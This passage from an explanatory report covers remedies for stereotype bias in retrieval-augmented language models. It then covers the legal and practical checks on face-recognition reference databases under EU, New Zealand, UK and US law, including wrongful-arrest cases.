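Filtering for relevance doesn't reliably remove bias, because a stereotype can be relevant to the question. Zhang and colleagues tested CRAG, a method that drops documents it classifies as incorrect and searches again. With stereotyped documents, Qwen-7B-Instruct's Diff-Bias score was higher with CRAG (30.0) than without it (24.0). Self-RAG, which trains a model to decide when to retrieve documents and to evaluate its own answers, lowered the score to 17.6. But with anti-stereotyped documents, the Self-RAG version was more biased than the ordinary model (16.5 compared with 10.2).

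Retrieving fewer documents doesn't reliably reduce bias either. Across three models, bias on ambiguous questions rose sharply when they retrieved only three documents. With more than five, it leveled off or fell, probably because the extra documents were less relevant.

### Changing the language model

Preference training adjusts a model's weights so that it favors better answers. Zhang and colleagues used a version called direct preference optimization (DPO), with 8,000 dialogues that each had a less biased answer and a more biased one. They compared it with three methods that left the weights alone:

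- Worked examples showed the model four questions with unbiased answers.
- Two-step prompting replaced the social groups with placeholders, asked for a first answer, then told the model to ignore stereotypes and answer again.
- A summarizer used another language model to rewrite the retrieved documents in neutral language.

The table gives the Diff-Bias scores for ambiguous questions about gender with stereotyped documents. A dash means that they didn't report that combination.

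| Model | No remedy | Worked examples | Two-step prompting | Summarizer | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.5 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 6.4 | – |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 24.0 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 14.0 | 13.6 | 20.4 | 9.5 | – |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 4.6 | 2.4 | 16.8 | −3.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | – | – | – | 10.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO is more robust than prompting. DPO lowered the bias score for all three models they trained, while the worked examples and two-step prompting sometimes made bias much worse. But the reductions were small, and Qwen-7B-Instruct still scored 21.7 after DPO, more than twice its original score of 10.0 without documents.

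The case for the summarizer is stronger than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion suggests. It reduced the bias of Qwen-7B-Instruct by 5.7 points, compared with 2.3 for DPO, and required no training. It overcorrected Qwen-14B-Instruct, whose remaining bias was about as large as with DPO but went against the stereotype. Zhang and colleagues report that the summarizer didn't make the answers less accurate. However, it adds a second model to every query and, in a real collection, might remove details that a user needs.

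None of these methods checks whether a document is true. A neutral summary of last year's leave policy is still out of date.

### Checking a match against independent evidence

People who act on a match can prevent harm from either kind of database fault by checking the match against evidence that doesn't depend on the database or on the person's appearance. Suppose the software's top candidate is the right person in 50 of 100 investigations, and a check clears 90% of the wrong candidates but also 5% of the right ones. About 47 right candidates and five wrong ones remain, so about 90% of the remaining suspects are the right person.

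A photo lineup lets more lookalikes through. If it clears only half of the wrong candidates, about 25 of them remain, and only about 65% of the remaining suspects are the right person. Bank records and phone locations are usually better checks because a lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to have been at the scene.

Richard Dillon's case in Florida provides an example of such evidence. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf, a query of license plate readers indicated that his vehicles weren't in the county around the time of the incident. The suspect was supposedly a regular at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, but Dillon lived hundreds of miles away in Fort Myers. He also had distinctive features that the suspect lacked. The complaint alleges that the officer omitted all of this, and the poor quality of the probe image, from the warrant application.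 The police did not need a better gallery or algorithm to discover the mistake.

Dillon wasn't the only person wrongly arrested there. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames the police for treating the software's candidates as probable cause, the level of evidence US law requires for an arrest. Gathering independent evidence takes time, and some correct leads won't result in an arrest because no such evidence exists. In an urgent search for a missing person, officers may reasonably act on a match before gathering other evidence, since knocking on the wrong door does much less harm than a wrongful arrest.

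### Does the EU AI Act cover the reference database?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers parts of the problem. It uses the term "reference database" in its definition of remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance without their active involvement. But its detailed rules on data quality apply to the data developers use to build and test a model.

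Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security camera footage. The ban doesn't cover a gallery of arrest photographs or a shop's watchlist, because the operators choose whom to photograph and enroll. It also doesn't require a lawfully collected gallery to be balanced or accurate. Its wording may not cover someone who searches a scraped database that another company built, although data protection law may still forbid the search.

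Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets quality standards for high-risk systems, which include remote biometric identification and some uses of AI in hiring. RGPD's *Article 10 Data and data governance* and Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025) both quote it as covering training, validation and testing data sets. These must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

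A database that the system consults only at run time doesn't naturally fit that list. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's learnable parameters, and adding a face to a gallery changes none of them. Under the rule on testing data, a developer who sells a search tool for large police galleries should arguably test it on similar galleries. If a developer also trains on a customer's gallery, Article 10 covers that use. But neither point means that Article 10 requires the police to remove a wrong entry.

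Article 26(4) is more promising because it applies to deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system and used to produce its output. A gallery photograph seems to fit, since the operator provides it and the result depends on it. A narrower reading would count only the probe, or in RAG, the user's question. The wording supports the broader reading but doesn't settle it.

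Even on the broader reading, Article 26(4) has gaps. Unlike Article 10, it doesn't mention errors, so an operator could argue that a false accusation against a real customer is still relevant to a watchlist of shoplifters, though a regulator could reply that an innocent person's photograph is irrelevant to such a list. It is also unclear whom a watchlist should represent. It can't sensibly mirror the general population, because most people should not be on it.

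Many document collections fall outside these rules. A chatbot that answers questions about annual leave is unlikely to be a high-risk system. If a manager uses the chatbot to choose between two candidates for promotion, it probably is high-risk, and slanted performance reviews in its files become a legal issue as well as a practical one.

### When the EU rules apply

Articles 10 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments did not postpone the existing bans, and they raised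 the number of banned practices from eight to ten.

A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exemption is a poor fit for reference databases, because a police force could add a million photographs to a gallery without any obvious change to the system's design, even though the false match rate for each search would rise. The original Act does set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

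One amendment, the new Article 4a, could help operators find composition skew now. An operator needs to know people's ethnicity to measure whether a gallery over-represents an ethnic group, but EU law normally restricts the use of such data. Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias. They must show that anonymous or synthetic data wouldn't work, restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The article mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs, which describes the loop in which a false match leads to an arrest and then to another photograph. The amendment permits these checks but doesn't require them.

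### Data protection and New Zealand's biometric rules

Data protection law applies more directly to entry errors because it covers personal records whether or not they are used to train a model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask for corrections. It is much less useful against composition skew, which can exist even when every record is accurate and lawful.

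New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code took effect in November 2025, and organizations that already used biometrics had until August 2026 to comply. Rule 7 lets people request corrections, and rule 8 deals with accuracy.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, uses a shop's watchlist of violent customers to explain the rules. If the shop enrolled the wrong person, it must remove that person's biometric information completely. If the customer was never on the list but looks like someone who is, the mistake lies in the match, so the shop has to consider other changes:

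- adding a note about past false matches, which staff would see at the next alert
- replacing the enrolled person's photograph with a better one
- removing the enrolled person if the photograph is too poor
- reviewing the threshold and how staff check alerts

The shop may therefore have to change someone else's record to protect the customer who complained. This approach treats accuracy as a property of the whole system, including the photograph, the threshold and the staff, and other laws could usefully copy it.

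Better records can also help the enrolled person. In another of the regulator's examples, a company's door system repeatedly rejects an employee who should have access. The company finds that the stored photograph is of poor quality, deletes it and makes a new template from a new photograph.

But the correction process helps only people who know about the error, and it doesn't show an operator whether one ethnic group is over-represented.

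### Who can be put on a police watchlist in the UK?

In *Bridges*, decided in August 2020, the Court of Appeal for England and Wales found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force for scanning faces in Cardiff. The court objected that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The watchlist could include people the police just wanted intelligence about, which could cover almost anyone.

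The ruling makes enrollment a legal issue in its own right. A police force needs clear rules on who may be listed, however accurate its algorithm is. The court also required the police to examine the software, and found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The court did not ban live face recognition. It rejected Bridges's argument that the effect on his privacy was disproportionate, and police have since used the technology widely under revised policies. The ruling leaves gaps. A clear policy can still produce a skewed watchlist, for example by listing everyone wanted for an offense that police pursue mainly in certain neighborhoods. The case concerned live cameras, not searches of the Police National Database. The human rights and equality duties at issue bind public bodies, so they don't directly apply to a private watchlist such as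 Facewatch's.

The government plans a dedicated law on police use of face recognition. A public Home Office consultation, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, proposed a new body to oversee this and similar technologies. Until Parliament passes such a law, police must rely on *Bridges*, general data protection and equality law, and their own guidance. The new law would help people like Alvi Choudhury if it required police to delete the photographs of people they release without charge.

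### Is a match enough for an arrest in the United States?

In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled on November 6, 2026, that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a face search matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he wasn't at the bank at the time.

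Osorio is suing the detective, who works for the police in Florence, Kentucky. According to the complaint, the department's own policy lets officers use face recognition to find leads, but not as the only basis for identifying someone. The detective denies wrongdoing and argues that he has qualified immunity, which shields American officials from many lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to grant him immunity at this stage, finding good reason to believe that a court wouldn't have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

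The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't decide who will win. At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. A trial court's decision also doesn't bind judges elsewhere. Even so, the ruling gives police a reason to investigate a match before arresting someone, because officers who don't may have to pay damages.

Courts can apply this rule only if they know that police used face recognition. In Ohio, Cleveland police concealed their use of it when they applied for a warrant to search the home of a murder suspect named Tolbert, according to ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*. Police found evidence in the home, and the search led to a murder charge, but the trial judge excluded the evidence, and prosecutors appealed. Excluding evidence can harm victims if the suspect is guilty.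 If police disclose the face recognition search when they apply for a warrant, a judge can decide whether they have enough other evidence before they enter someone's home.

New Jersey lawmakers are considering a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Such a rule and the Kentucky decision both apply after the search. They could protect a wrongly matched person from arrest, but police could still keep that person's photograph in the gallery and get the same false match again.
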